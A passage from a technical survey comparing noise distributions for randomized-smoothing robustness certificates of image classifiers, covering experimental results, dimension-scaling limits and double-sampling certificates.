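The uniform radius is less than a tenth of the step between adjacent pixel values, so it doesn't rule out any change that an attacker could store in an ordinary image file. Gaussian noise is the best of the three for ℓ∞, as the near-spherical crystal suggests, but its ℓ∞ radius is the ℓ2 radius divided by √d, so it shrinks as images get larger.

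## Which noise certifies the most images in experiments?

Yang and colleagues trained and certified separate networks for each type of noise to find out how strong a vote the networks reach under each. Against an ℓ1 attacker, uniform noise certified more images than Laplace noise at every radius in their results table, on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

### The 2020 comparison

They used a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a Wide ResNet 40-2, a 40-layer network with extra channels in each layer, for CIFAR-10. The basic training method was noise augmentation, which adds the smoothing noise to the training images. They again matched the noises by variance, and certified with 100,000 noisy copies per image and α = 0.001. For each noise and radius, the table gives the highest certified accuracy that any σ achieved, in per cent:

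| ℓ1 radius | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48 | 40 | 31 | 26 | 22 | 19 | 17 | 14 |
| ImageNet, uniform | 55 | 49 | 46 | 42 | 37 | 33 | 28 | 25 |
| ImageNet, uniform with stability training | 60 | 55 | 51 | 48 | 45 | 43 | 41 | 39 |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61 | 39 | 24 | 16 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70 | 59 | 51 | 43 | 33 | 27 | 22 | 18 |
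| CIFAR-10, uniform with stability training | 70 | 60 | 53 | 47 | 43 | 39 | 35 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10, the same with pre-training | 74 | 62 | 55 | 48 | 43 | 40 | 37 | 33 |

Entries in the same row can come from different values of σ, so a single network need not achieve a whole row.

The Laplace rows come from a replication of a 2019 experiment in which Teng, Lee and Yuan used adversarial training. Yang and colleagues matched the 2019 accuracies with noise augmentation. With noise augmentation alone, uniform noise leads by 7 to 16 points on ImageNet and 9 to 27 points on CIFAR-10. The 27% for uniform noise on CIFAR-10 at radius 3 is close to the 29.2% that Lin and colleagues measured by sampling real votes.

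Stability training also penalises f for classifying clean and noisy copies of an image differently. Only the uniform networks in the table had this training, so those rows do not isolate the effect of the noise. Yang and colleagues claim an advantage of more than 30 points over earlier work on CIFAR-10 at radii of 1.5 and above. That is the lead of uniform noise, combined with stability training and pre-training on a downsized ImageNet, over Laplace noise. Without the stability training and pre-training, the lead is 15 to 27 points.

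The table has no Gaussian row because Yang and colleagues plot the Gaussian results as a curve. They report that uniform noise does significantly better. Cohen and colleagues' ℓ2 results on ImageNet can also be read as ℓ1 results, because the two radii are equal under Gaussian noise. Like Yang and colleagues, they used a ResNet-50 with noise augmentation. Their best certified accuracies were 49%, 37% and 29% at radii 0.5, 1 and 1.5, compared with 48%, 40% and 31% for Laplace noise. On 500 test images, differences this small could be due to chance. At radius 2, Gaussian noise certified 19% and Laplace noise 26%, but Cohen and colleagues trained no network above σ = 1.

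### Which noise levels won

Part of uniform noise's advantage comes from the vote that each formula requires. These are the values of p_A needed to certify a given ℓ1 radius:

| Radius | σ | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 1.5 | impossible | 0.996 | 0.988 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

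When σ is large compared with the radius, uniform noise needs the smallest majority to certify an image. At σ = 3.5, an image whose top class gets 85% of the votes is certified at radius 4 under uniform noise, but not under Gaussian or Laplace noise.

However, Yang and colleagues did not make this comparison at σ = 3.5, because they trained only the cube-shaped noises above σ = 1.5. They do not list which σ gave the best result at each radius, and their plot of results by noise level stops at σ = 1.25. But uniform noise has a maximum certifiable radius at each σ, which narrows down the possibilities. Among the noise levels they trained, uniform noise needs at least σ = 1.75 to certify a radius of 3 and at least σ = 2.5 to certify a radius of 4. Every uniform result from radius 3 upwards therefore comes from a noise level at which they trained no Laplace network.

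At radius 4, the Laplace networks needed 98.8% of the vote because σ was at most 1.5. With σ = 3.5 they would have needed 90%, but on much noisier images. Laplace noise might then have certified more than 14% of ImageNet, so the gap at large radii may be partly due to the choice of noise levels. The gap at radius 1 is harder to attribute to that choice, since both noises could use σ = 1 and σ = 1.5, which already give Laplace noise a reasonable threshold.

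### Networks learn better under uniform noise

The thresholds are only part of the explanation, because some networks are also more accurate under uniform noise. Yang and colleagues compared three architectures on CIFAR-10. At a given σ, a fully connected network with two hidden layers was equally accurate under uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, was much more accurate under uniform noise, and the difference was larger still for the Wide ResNet.

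Uniform noise also certified the most images with the fully connected network, but by a smaller margin. The better formula therefore helps on its own, but Yang and colleagues conclude that much more of the improvement comes from how well a network trains under the noise.

To find out why, they applied a fixed rotation in the space of all 3,072 colour values, which mixes every value with every other. Uniform noise kept some of its advantage in training accuracy when they applied this rotation only to the images, but lost it when they rotated only the noise. They attribute the effect to an interaction between the noise, convolutional layers and natural images.

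The rotation helps explain the second result. Each rotated noise value is a weighted sum of thousands of independent values, so it is almost exactly normal, whatever the original distribution. A network therefore receives nearly the same noise in all three cases.

One possible reason for the remaining difference is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Suppose 25 neighbouring pixels have the same brightness and the noise has σ = 1. The average of the noisy values is typically off by 0.2 under any of the three noises, and under Gaussian noise no unbiased estimate is more accurate. Under uniform noise, the midpoint between the largest and smallest values is typically off by only 0.09, because the noise has sharp limits. Under Laplace noise, the median is off by about 0.15. A convolutional network looks at small patches and could learn to exploit these patterns, whereas rotating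 the image destroys the patches and rotating the noise removes its sharp limits. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the experiments.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether it helps to train a network on one type of noise and classify with another. It did not help at σ = 0.5, where each network had its highest clean accuracy under the type of noise used to train it. A network trained on an easier noise therefore does not automatically handle a harder one.

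### Equal noise or equal accuracy?

Matching the noises by variance seems fair, but it can reverse the ranking. Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, show this with the average certified radius, which counts a misclassified image as having radius 0. Their results on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer network were:

| Noise | σ | Clean accuracy | Average ℓ1 radius |
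|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.25 | 76.4% | 0.430 |
| Uniform | 0.25 | 86.4% | 0.331 |
| Uniform | 1.00 | 75.2% | 0.967 |

At the same clean accuracy, uniform noise gives an average certified radius more than twice as large as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25. The uniform noise in this comparison has four times the standard deviation. When both use σ = 0.25, Gaussian noise appears better, but uniform noise cannot certify a radius above 0.43 at this σ and labels ten percentage points more of the clean images correctly.

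Clean accuracy depends only on whether the correct label wins the vote, not on the radius formula. The ten-point difference at σ = 0.25 is therefore direct evidence that networks classify images better under uniform noise than under Gaussian noise of the same variance.

Nandi and colleagues recommend comparing defences at equal clean accuracy, because a user cares about the accuracy lost on ordinary images, not the value of σ. Yang and colleagues instead choose the best σ at each radius to find the best noise for an attacker of known strength. The average radius, by contrast, combines all strengths, so a few very large radii can make up for many small ones.

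### Why UCAN favours Laplace noise

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) recommends Laplace noise against ℓ1 attackers. Its method, UCAN, gives each colour value its own amount of noise. It draws ordinary noise, multiplies the noise on value i by a factor sᵢ, and may add a fixed offset μᵢ.

The certificate comes from dividing each colour value by its own sᵢ, which turns the uneven noise back into ordinary noise, so the usual theorem applies. The certified change to value i can therefore be sᵢ times as large as before. The certificate covers an attack δ if the list of ratios δᵢ/sᵢ has a norm of at most R, the ordinary radius. The offsets do not affect this condition because they shift the original and attacked images equally.

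The certified region is now stretched in some directions and narrow in others. The guaranteed radius is R times the smallest factor, since an attacker may choose the weakest direction. Hong and colleagues also report R times the geometric mean of the factors, which measures the region's overall size but, as they say, is not a guarantee. If an image had only two colour values, with factors 0.25 and 4, and R were 1, the size measure would be 1, but the guaranteed radius would be 0.25.

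They set the factors and offsets in three ways. The simplest is a fixed pattern with less noise in the centre of the image, where the object usually is, than at the edges. The second learns one set of factors and offsets for the whole dataset. The third, which they call certification-wise noise, uses small neural networks to produce new factors and offsets for each image.

With certification-wise noise, they report these certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

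| ℓ1 radius | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 84 | 82 | 76 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian | 81 | 77 | 72 | 66 | 61 | 56 | 47 | 0 |
| Laplace | 75 | 70 | 66 | 61 | 57 | 52 | 50 | 46 |

Uniform noise certifies the most images up to radius 1.5, Gaussian noise from 2 to 3, and Laplace noise only at 3.5 and 4, so these figures do not clearly favour Laplace noise.

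The fixed variance explains why the leading noise changes at both ends. Hong and colleagues set the variance of the original noise to 1, and the networks that produce the factors cannot output a value above 1. Uniform noise therefore cannot certify a radius above 1.73. With 100,000 copies, the limit is 3.81 for Gaussian noise and 6.28 for Laplace noise. The zeros appear exactly at the radii above these limits. Yang and colleagues let uniform noise go up to σ = 3.5, so it remained in the comparison at all eight radii.

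The table's columns are labelled as radii, so the table does not report the size measure. Even if it did, the size measure would not explain the zeros, because it has the same ceilings when no factor exceeds 1.

### What the certification-wise figures certify

The variance does not explain why the accuracies are so high. Hong and colleagues list an ordinary Gaussian classifier that certifies 7% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 2, and therefore also at an ℓ1 radius of 2. Certification-wise Gaussian noise certifies 66%.

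Uneven noise cannot account for most of this. With Gaussian noise, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of at most 3.81, so certifying 3.5 requires every factor to be between 0.92 and the maximum of 1. The noise is therefore almost the same on every colour value for the 47% of images certified at 3.5. Certifying those images also requires more than 99.97% of the vote. In the experiments of Nandi and colleagues, an ordinary network trained and tested with Gaussian noise at σ = 1 gave the correct label even a bare majority on only 46% of images.

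The gain more likely comes from the offsets. A network computes them from the clean image, and Hong and colleagues train that network to make classification easier. They report that it generates large offsets to compensate for the strong noise.

An extreme case shows how misleading this could be. Suppose the offset network contains an undefended classifier and adds one of ten fixed patterns to the image, depending on the label that classifier predicts. Noise with σ = 1 cannot hide a strong pattern spread over 3,072 colour values, so f can recover the predicted label from almost every noisy copy. Every image that the undefended classifier labels correctly then gets a radius close to the maximum. But an attacker who fools the undefended classifier with a tiny change to the image also changes the pattern, and therefore the final answer.

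The theorem is still correct in this case, because it keeps the offsets fixed while the image changes. Hong and colleagues discuss the difficulty in earlier methods whose noise depends on the input, and argue that UCAN avoids it by computing the noise from the clean image and holding it fixed. But a deployed system has only the image it receives, which may already have been attacked. Their prediction procedure generates the factors and offsets from that image, so the certificate does not cover the resulting answer.

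The fixed patterns and the dataset-wide settings avoid this problem because they are the same for every input, but their gains are much smaller. In tests with Gaussian noise against ℓ2 attackers, the dataset-wide settings improved certified accuracy modestly, while the fixed patterns helped slightly on some datasets and made CIFAR-10 worse. Both did better on the size measure than on the guaranteed radius. The certification-wise table is therefore weak evidence about which noise to deploy, even at the radii where no noise has reached its ceiling.

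### Results for ℓ2 and ℓ∞

For ℓ2, Yang and colleagues tried several other noises with spherical level sets, including uniform noise in a ball and noises with longer tails. After tuning, these only matched the Gaussian on CIFAR-10. A sharp peak at zero, an idea they attribute to Zhang and colleagues, did not help here either.

Against ℓ∞ attackers, spherical noises certified more images than cube-shaped or diamond-shaped ones, as expected from the near-spherical Wulff crystal. The certified ℓ∞ radii are small in absolute terms. On CIFAR-10, certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 with Gaussian noise requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.43. In the tables of Hong and colleagues, the ordinary Gaussian classifier certifies 61% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 and 43% at 0.5, so for around half of the images it can certify a change of up to two steps out of 255 in every colour value. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires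 an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and the classifier certifies 9% of images at 1.75.

Testing noises one at a time may miss a better one, so *UniCR* (Hong, Wang and Hong, 2022) searches for the noise numerically. Its method needs no formula for the radius and can therefore handle any continuous density. For a trial direction, it lengthens or shortens the perturbation until the worst-case vote is tied, estimating the probabilities from random draws. It then searches for the direction that needs the shortest perturbation, using a particle swarm, in which a group of trial solutions moves towards the best ones found so far. The length of that shortest perturbation is the reported radius.

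If the swarm search misses the shortest perturbation, the reported radius is too large. For noises with a known formula, the numerical radii were close to the exact ones, and in separate tests a range of real attacks failed to fool the classifier. Neither check proves that the search finds the shortest perturbation for a new noise.

UniCR uses this calculation to choose a noise in two ways. The first tries a grid of settings, trains a network for each, and keeps the setting with the largest area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. The second keeps the trained network fixed and adjusts the noise for each test image. Hong and colleagues report gains in overall performance of up to 38.78% over earlier methods, and conclude that Laplace noise is not optimal for ℓ1 and Gaussian noise is not optimal for ℓ2.

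The first conclusion agrees with the 2020 results, in which uniform noise beat Laplace noise. The second conflicts with the finding that no spherical alternative surpassed the Gaussian. The second conclusion could still be right, since UniCR is not limited to spherical noises, but the evidence for it is weaker than an exact certificate would provide. Adjusting the noise for each image has the same problem as UCAN's certification-wise noise, because in deployment the adjustment would use the attacked image.

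### Attackers who may use either norm

A network smoothed with uniform noise has almost no certified protection against ℓ2 attacks. A defender who does not know which norm an attacker will use may therefore want both certificates. Nandi and colleagues smooth one network twice, once with Gaussian and once with uniform noise, and combine the answers by these rules:

- if the two labels agree, return the label with the larger of the two radii in each norm;
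- if only one classifier abstains, return the other's label and radii;
- if the labels differ or both classifiers abstain, abstain.

The larger radius provides a weaker guarantee than an ordinary certificate. Suppose the two classifiers agree on an image, with ℓ1 radii of 0.6 under uniform noise and 0.4 under Gaussian noise. After a perturbation of length 0.5, the uniform classifier still returns the same label, but the Gaussian one may not, and then the combined system abstains. An attacker may therefore be able to block an answer with a perturbation of length between 0.4 and 0.6. A wrong answer is also possible if the uniform vote is so close to a tie that sampling makes that classifier abstain, because the combined system then relies on the Gaussian classifier alone.

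Nandi and colleagues want a single network to work with both Gaussian and uniform noise, so they train it on the sum of the two, which they call normal-uniform noise. The sum has thinner tails than a Gaussian of the same variance, and they argue that fewer extreme values make training more stable. They trained one network on Gaussian noise and another on normal-uniform noise, both with σ = 0.331, and then smoothed both with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25. Clean accuracy was 68.0% with Gaussian training and 75.2% with normal-uniform training. A network trained on Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25 reached 77.6%, consistent with the earlier result that clean accuracy is best when the training noise matches the test noise, but its average ℓ2 radius was 0.429, compared with 0.450 for normal-uniform training.

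They also add a training penalty that makes f respond similarly to the combined noise and to each of its parts. The comparison with Gaussian smoothing, grouped by clean accuracy, gave these average radii on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Clean accuracy | ℓ1 | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 45.9% | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Gaussian with a consistency penalty | 46.0% | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| Normal-uniform, combined certificate | 45.1% | 0.823 | 0.769 |
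| Gaussian | 60.3% | 0.527 | 0.527 |
| Gaussian with a consistency penalty | 60.5% | 0.734 | 0.734 |
| Normal-uniform, combined certificate | 60.3% | 0.783 | 0.742 |
| Gaussian | 74.3% | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| Gaussian with a consistency penalty | 74.4% | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| Normal-uniform, combined certificate | 74.5% | 0.577 | 0.556 |

Most of the improvement over plain Gaussian smoothing comes from the consistency penalty, an earlier method that penalises f for giving different outputs on different noisy copies. The combined method increases the average ℓ1 radius by 6% to 8% and the ℓ2 radius by 1% to 2% over that stronger baseline. At a clean accuracy of about 71%, which the table omits, its ℓ2 radius is slightly smaller than the baseline's.

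The combined method is a poor choice if the attacker is known to be limited in ℓ1. At a clean accuracy of about 75%, plain uniform smoothing had an average ℓ1 radius of 0.967, compared with 0.577 for the combined method. But uniform smoothing's ℓ1 radius converts to an ℓ2 radius of only 0.017, compared with 0.556 for the combined method.

The combination rules allow the two classifiers to use different networks. A defender could pair a network trained on uniform noise at σ = 1 with one trained on Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25, since both label about 75% of clean images correctly. Where their labels agreed, the pair would keep the large ℓ1 radius of the first and the ℓ2 radius of the second, but it would abstain on any clean image they labelled differently.

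## How far can any noise distribution go as images grow larger?

An ℓ∞ attacker who changes all d colour values of an image by ε makes a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε√d, which is why a Gaussian ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. The larger the image, the less a given ℓ2 radius is worth:

| Image size | d | ℓ∞ radius from an ℓ2 radius of 1 | ℓ2 radius needed for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 |
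|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 4.6/255 | 1.74 |
| 224 × 224 (ImageNet) | 150,528 | 0.66/255 | 12.2 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 3,145,728 | 0.14/255 | 55.6 |

Researchers often test ℓ∞ defences at 8/255, which is far beyond the ImageNet certificates described so far. Guaranteeing that radius on ImageNet requires an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 noisy copies, the certified ℓ2 radius cannot exceed 3.8σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.2, but Cohen and colleagues went no higher than σ = 1 on ImageNet. They certified an ℓ2 radius of 3 for 12% of images, which guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of just under 2/255.

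The conversion extends to every ℓp norm, (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p), with p above 2. The Gaussian certificate then guarantees an ℓp radius of R × d^(1/p − 1/2). This radius is inversely proportional to the fourth root of d for p = 4 and to the square root of d for ℓ∞.

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions might give equally natural guarantees for other norms. In 2020 three groups published evidence against this for ℓp norms with p above 2. Under different assumptions, each found that the certified radius scales at best as d^(1/p − 1/2), where d is the input dimension. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate, so under those assumptions another distribution could improve the radius only by a constant factor.

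### Independent noise on every colour value

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) studies noise drawn independently for each colour value from one symmetric distribution with standard deviation σ. A certificate must hold for every base classifier, so one bad classifier is enough to limit it. The one used in the paper adds up all the noise values and returns c_A if the sum is below a threshold.

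An attacker who raises each of an image's d colour values by ε moves their sum by εd. Positive and negative noise values partly cancel, so the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d. The attacker therefore needs an ε of order σ/√d to push the sum past the threshold.

To get an exact limit, Kumar and colleagues used Chebyshev's inequality, which restricts how often any quantity with a given variance can stray far from its mean. With two labels, no ℓ∞ certificate based on the vote can exceed

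σ/√(2d(1 − p_A)).

They proved another limit for generalized Gaussian noise, whose density on each colour value is proportional to e^(−(|t|/b)^q). This family includes Laplace noise (q = 1) and Gaussian noise (q = 2), and it approaches uniform noise as q grows. In multiples of σ/√d, the limits compare with the Gaussian certificate as follows:

| p_A | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
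| Gaussian certificate | 0.67 | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.09 |
| Limit for any independent noise | 1.41 | 2.24 | 7.07 | 22.4 |
| Limit for generalized Gaussian noise | 4.71 | 6.07 | 8.58 | 10.5 |

For Laplace and uniform noise, the true limit on the radius is much lower than the doubling or tripling that the table suggests might be possible. The sum of thousands of independent values from either distribution is almost exactly normal. The threshold in the example therefore lies close to σ√d × Φ⁻¹(p_A), and dividing by d gives the Gaussian radius. Unless p_A is extremely close to 1, neither noise can do noticeably better than Gaussian noise against an ℓ∞ attacker. This agrees with the direct ℓ∞ radii calculated earlier for CIFAR-10, where Gaussian noise had the largest radius of the three.

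Kumar and colleagues prove an even lower limit for uniform noise on a cube. Its certified ℓ∞ radius is below 2λ/d, no matter how strongly the vote favours one class. At λ = 1, this limit is 0.17/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.003/255 on ImageNet.

They also give a limit of 2b/d, in every norm, for noise spread evenly over an ℓ1 ball of radius b. Much of the decline with image size comes from holding b fixed, because the standard deviation per colour value, σ, is then about 1.41b/d and the noise gets weaker as the image grows. At a fixed σ, their limit is about 1.41σ for images of any size.

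A different noise might still help if networks predicted the same class much more often under it. Kumar and colleagues retrained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 for several values of q and found that, at a given σ, the shape of the noise had almost no effect on p_A for the median image. This is hard to reconcile with the higher accuracy that Yang and colleagues and Nandi and colleagues measured under uniform noise. But even if uniform noise has an advantage, it would change only the constant factor and not the rate, provided the advantage is the same size at every resolution.

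### How large the noise has to be

In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) fixed the radius ε and asked how much noise it requires. They required g's label to stay the same within ℓ∞ distance ε of any image where the top label's share of the vote exceeds the runner-up's by more than γ. They allowed any noise distribution, including those in which the noise is not independent across colour values.

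For this to hold for every f, no permitted shift can change the probability of any region by more than γ, so the noise must be wide. Along a single line, if the shift has length v, no interval of length v can hold more than a fraction γ of the noise's probability, so the noise must extend over at least 1/γ such intervals.

An ℓ∞ attacker can make long shifts in many perpendicular directions. With four colour values, the attacker can add ε times any of these patterns:

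- (+1, +1, +1, +1)
- (+1, −1, +1, −1)
- (+1, +1, −1, −1)
- (+1, −1, −1, +1)

All four are perpendicular to each other, and each shift has an ℓ2 length of 2ε. Blum and colleagues show that with d colour values there are at least d/2 perpendicular shifts of length ε√d. The noise must be wide along all of them, and by Pythagoras' theorem the squared widths add up. The average variance per colour value must be at least

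ε²d(1 − γ)/(800γ²).

This average could come from a few very noisy pixels. Repeatedly removing the colour value with the largest variance and applying the argument to the rest rules this out. The variance must therefore grow in proportion to d in at least 99% of the colour values. For a general p above 2, it must grow as d^(1 − 2/p).

Blum and colleagues conclude that dividing a Gaussian ℓ2 radius by √d is almost the best possible for ℓ∞. This is true of the growth rate, but the constant in their formula is very loose. For ε = 8/255 on ImageNet and a vote of 90% to 10%, the formula requires an average σ of at least 0.24, while the Gaussian certificate needs σ = 9.5. The theorem alone therefore doesn't rule out a much better noise distribution for images of realistic size.

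Gaussian noise with σ proportional to √d satisfies their robustness requirement despite having light tails, so their statement that independent noise must be heavy-tailed is too strong.

### Any certificate that uses only the vote

The most general of the 2020 results is by Yang and colleagues, who let the noise vary from one image to another in any way. Robustness alone would be easy to achieve by adding so much noise that g returns the same label for every image. They therefore impose two conditions:

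- **Robustness:** if a label has at least 1/2 + s of the vote at an image, it keeps at least half of the vote at every image within a distance ε.
- **Accuracy:** for any two images at a distance of 1 or more, some base classifier has vote shares that differ by at least a fixed amount.

The proof treats smoothing as a metric embedding, which maps the points of one space into another while roughly preserving their distances. Each image becomes a cloud of noisy copies, and two clouds are far apart if they hardly overlap. Robustness requires the clouds of nearby images to overlap heavily, but the clouds of distant images must be distinguishable for the classifier to be accurate.

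These conditions conflict because the ℓ∞ distance between two images doesn't grow with the number of colour values changed. Changing one colour value from 0 to 1 moves an image by a distance of 1, and so does changing all d of them. In Euclidean space, d perpendicular steps of length 1 lead to a point √d away, and distances between clouds follow a similar rule. If a full change to any single colour value noticeably separates the clouds, then changing every value at once separates them far more. The clouds can overlap heavily after all d changes only if each change alone separates them by a distance of order 1/√d.

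The cotype constant measures this mismatch, and for ℓp norms with p above 2 it grows at least as fast as d^(1/2 − 1/p). The certified radius can therefore be at most of order d^(1/p − 1/2). For ℓ1 and ℓ2, the theorem implies that the radius cannot grow with d. Yang and colleagues note that their certified ℓ1 radii on ImageNet were indeed about as large as those on CIFAR-10.

The theorem contains unspecified constants and covers only majorities with a small enough s, so it gives a rate but not a usable number. Its accuracy condition also deserves scrutiny for ℓ∞, because it has to hold even for two photographs that differ in a single colour value, and no image classifier needs to tell those apart. Yang and colleagues call the condition very mild because any base classifier can be used to tell the two images apart.

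### Larger images tolerate more noise

Cohen and colleagues had argued that larger images can tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information. Suppose a network classifies 32 × 32 images under noise with σ = 0.5. Averaging each 7 × 7 block of pixels shrinks a 224 × 224 image to 32 × 32, and averaging 49 independent noise values divides their standard deviation by 7. The same network can then handle the large image at σ = 3.5 with the same vote. The ℓ2 radius is seven times as large, but so is √d, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

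This is consistent with the three theorems. Kumar and colleagues' limits are proportional to σ, which grows here, and Blum and colleagues show that σ has to grow at this rate. Noise this strong hides any change to a single colour value, so it doesn't meet Yang and colleagues' accuracy condition, but the object in the picture may still be recognisable.

Kumar and colleagues tested the argument on CIFAR-10 images reduced to 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 pixels, with a separate network for each size. At σ = 0.12, p_A rose enough with resolution to outweigh the division by the power of d, so the certified radii for p > 2 were larger on the larger images.

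The advantage disappeared when Kumar and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at σ = 0.25. The median ℓ2 radius was not substantially larger on ImageNet, so the radii for higher norms shrank almost as fast as the formula predicts. They attribute this to people using high-resolution images for tasks that are difficult at low resolution.

However, this comparison kept σ fixed, while the argument is that σ can increase as images grow. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on ImageNet requires a σ of at least 3.2, which becomes 0.46 after averaging down to 32 × 32. A network that relied on averaging would have to pick the right class out of a thousand from a noisy 32 × 32 image, and do so for almost every noise sample. That may be possible for a few distinctive objects, but it won't work where the label depends on fine detail, because the noise hides that detail.

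### Measuring the network under a second noise

All three theorems concern certificates that use only vote shares under the smoothing noise. Yang and colleagues suggest collecting more information about f, and mention an earlier method that does so but takes about 100 times as long to compute.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, measure f's accuracy under a second noise distribution. They use it only to calculate the radius, so the smoothed classifier g doesn't change. For ImageNet, the second distribution is the smoothing noise restricted to draws whose ℓ2 length is at most some limit T.

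Suppose f labels 90% of noisy copies "panda", and the second measurement shows that f is right on every copy with noise shorter than T. All the errors then lie outside the ball of radius T, so the worst f that fits both measurements is less harmful than the worst f that fits only the first. The Neyman–Pearson lemma in its usual form can't handle two constraints, so Li and colleagues solve the dual problem, with one multiplier for each constraint.

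They prove that, with two classes, a single extra noise distribution could in principle reveal g's true radius. It would have to cover exactly the region where f returns one of the labels, and finding that region for a neural network is impractical.

Their main theorem instead assumes what they call concentration: f returns the correct label on all Gaussian noise up to length T, apart from a set of probability zero. If d is large enough, the certified ℓ2 radius is then at least

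0.02σ√d.

This is 1.1σ at CIFAR-10's dimension and 7.8σ at ImageNet's. The corresponding ℓ∞ radius is 0.02σ for any large d, so it no longer shrinks as images grow.

The √d arises because high-dimensional noise is almost perpendicular to any given perturbation. By Pythagoras' theorem, a perturbation of length r therefore adds about r² to the squared length of the noise. That squared length is typically σ²d, so r must be of order σ√d to change it by a large proportion.

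Ordinary Gaussian noise doesn't benefit, because its length hardly varies. On ImageNet it differs by only about 0.2% between draws, so even a slight increase can carry most noisy copies past T. Li and colleagues use a generalized noise that Zhang and colleagues had introduced, with density proportional to

‖z‖^(−2k) e^(−‖z‖²/2σ′²),

where ‖z‖ is the ℓ2 length of the noise and σ′ is set so that the variance matches that of Gaussian noise. (This noise has spherical level sets and is different from the generalized Gaussian noise of Kumar and colleagues.) With k just below d/2, its length varies by about 25% on ImageNet. The theorem requires k to be in this range.

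Sampling weakens the guarantee. Even if f classifies all 50,000 samples correctly, we can conclude only that it errs on less than about 0.015% of the shorter noise, and the certificate must hold even if those errors are in the worst possible places. In Li and colleagues' simulations, this uncertainty quickly suppressed the radius's growth with √d, though the radius remained larger than the ordinary one and increased with more samples.

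They compared the two certificates on the same networks, with 100,000 noisy copies per image in total. Certified accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Dataset and training | Certificate | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise augmentation | p_A only | 41.3 | 18.9 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| | Double sampling | 42.7 | 20.6 | 6.4 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, consistency penalty | p_A only | 50.9 | 32.3 | 13.8 | 5.1 |
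| | Double sampling | 52.5 | 35.2 | 15.3 | 6.5 |
| ImageNet, noise augmentation | p_A only | 47.0 | 33.2 | 13.7 | 3.6 |
| | Double sampling | 48.4 | 35.3 | 18.7 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet, consistency penalty | p_A only | 49.8 | 36.8 | 19.1 | 8.5 |
| | Double sampling | 52.4 | 39.3 | 22.6 | 10.4 |

The gains are consistent but small. At σ = 1, the theorem would give a radius of 7.8 on ImageNet, but double sampling certified at most about a tenth of the images even at radius 3.

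Every row uses the generalized noise. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian noise does as well or slightly better with strong training and the ordinary certificate. They hope that training designed for double sampling will change this, since existing training methods were developed for that certificate.

### Changing how the noise falls off

Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, tried to improve on this by replacing the square in the exponent with another power, η, for both ordinary Gaussian noise and the generalized noise of Li and colleagues. The ordinary Gaussian density becomes proportional to e^(−‖z‖^η/2s^η), where the scale s keeps the variance fixed.

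For the first family, they show that η makes almost no difference when d is large. At any moderate η, nearly every draw has a length close to σ√d, so the noise is practically uniform on a sphere of that radius. Its component along the attacker's direction is then almost normal, and the certificate approaches Cohen and colleagues' formula. The argument requires η to be much smaller than d, so it doesn't cover uniform noise in a ball, which is the limit as η grows without bound and gives a shorter certified radius.

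In the experiments with η between 1 and 8, certified accuracy differed by at most 0.7 percentage points at any radius. Many distributions therefore perform about as well as Gaussian noise for ℓ2, but none of these beats it by a meaningful margin.

The exponent matters much more for the generalized noise, and here theory and experiment disagree. If f satisfies the concentration assumption exactly, a smaller η usually gives a larger constant in front of σ√d. On real networks, Shu and colleagues found that a larger η was better. These are their ImageNet results with double sampling, in per cent:

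| Noise | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized, η = 0.25 | 41.4 | 20.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Generalized, η = 2 (Li and colleagues) | 48.5 | 35.2 | 18.8 | 6.1 | 2.2 |
| Generalized, η = 8 | 50.8 | 36.8 | 20.7 | 10.1 | 8.6 |
| Ordinary Gaussian | 51.6 | 38.0 | 21.5 | 11.4 | 10.1 |

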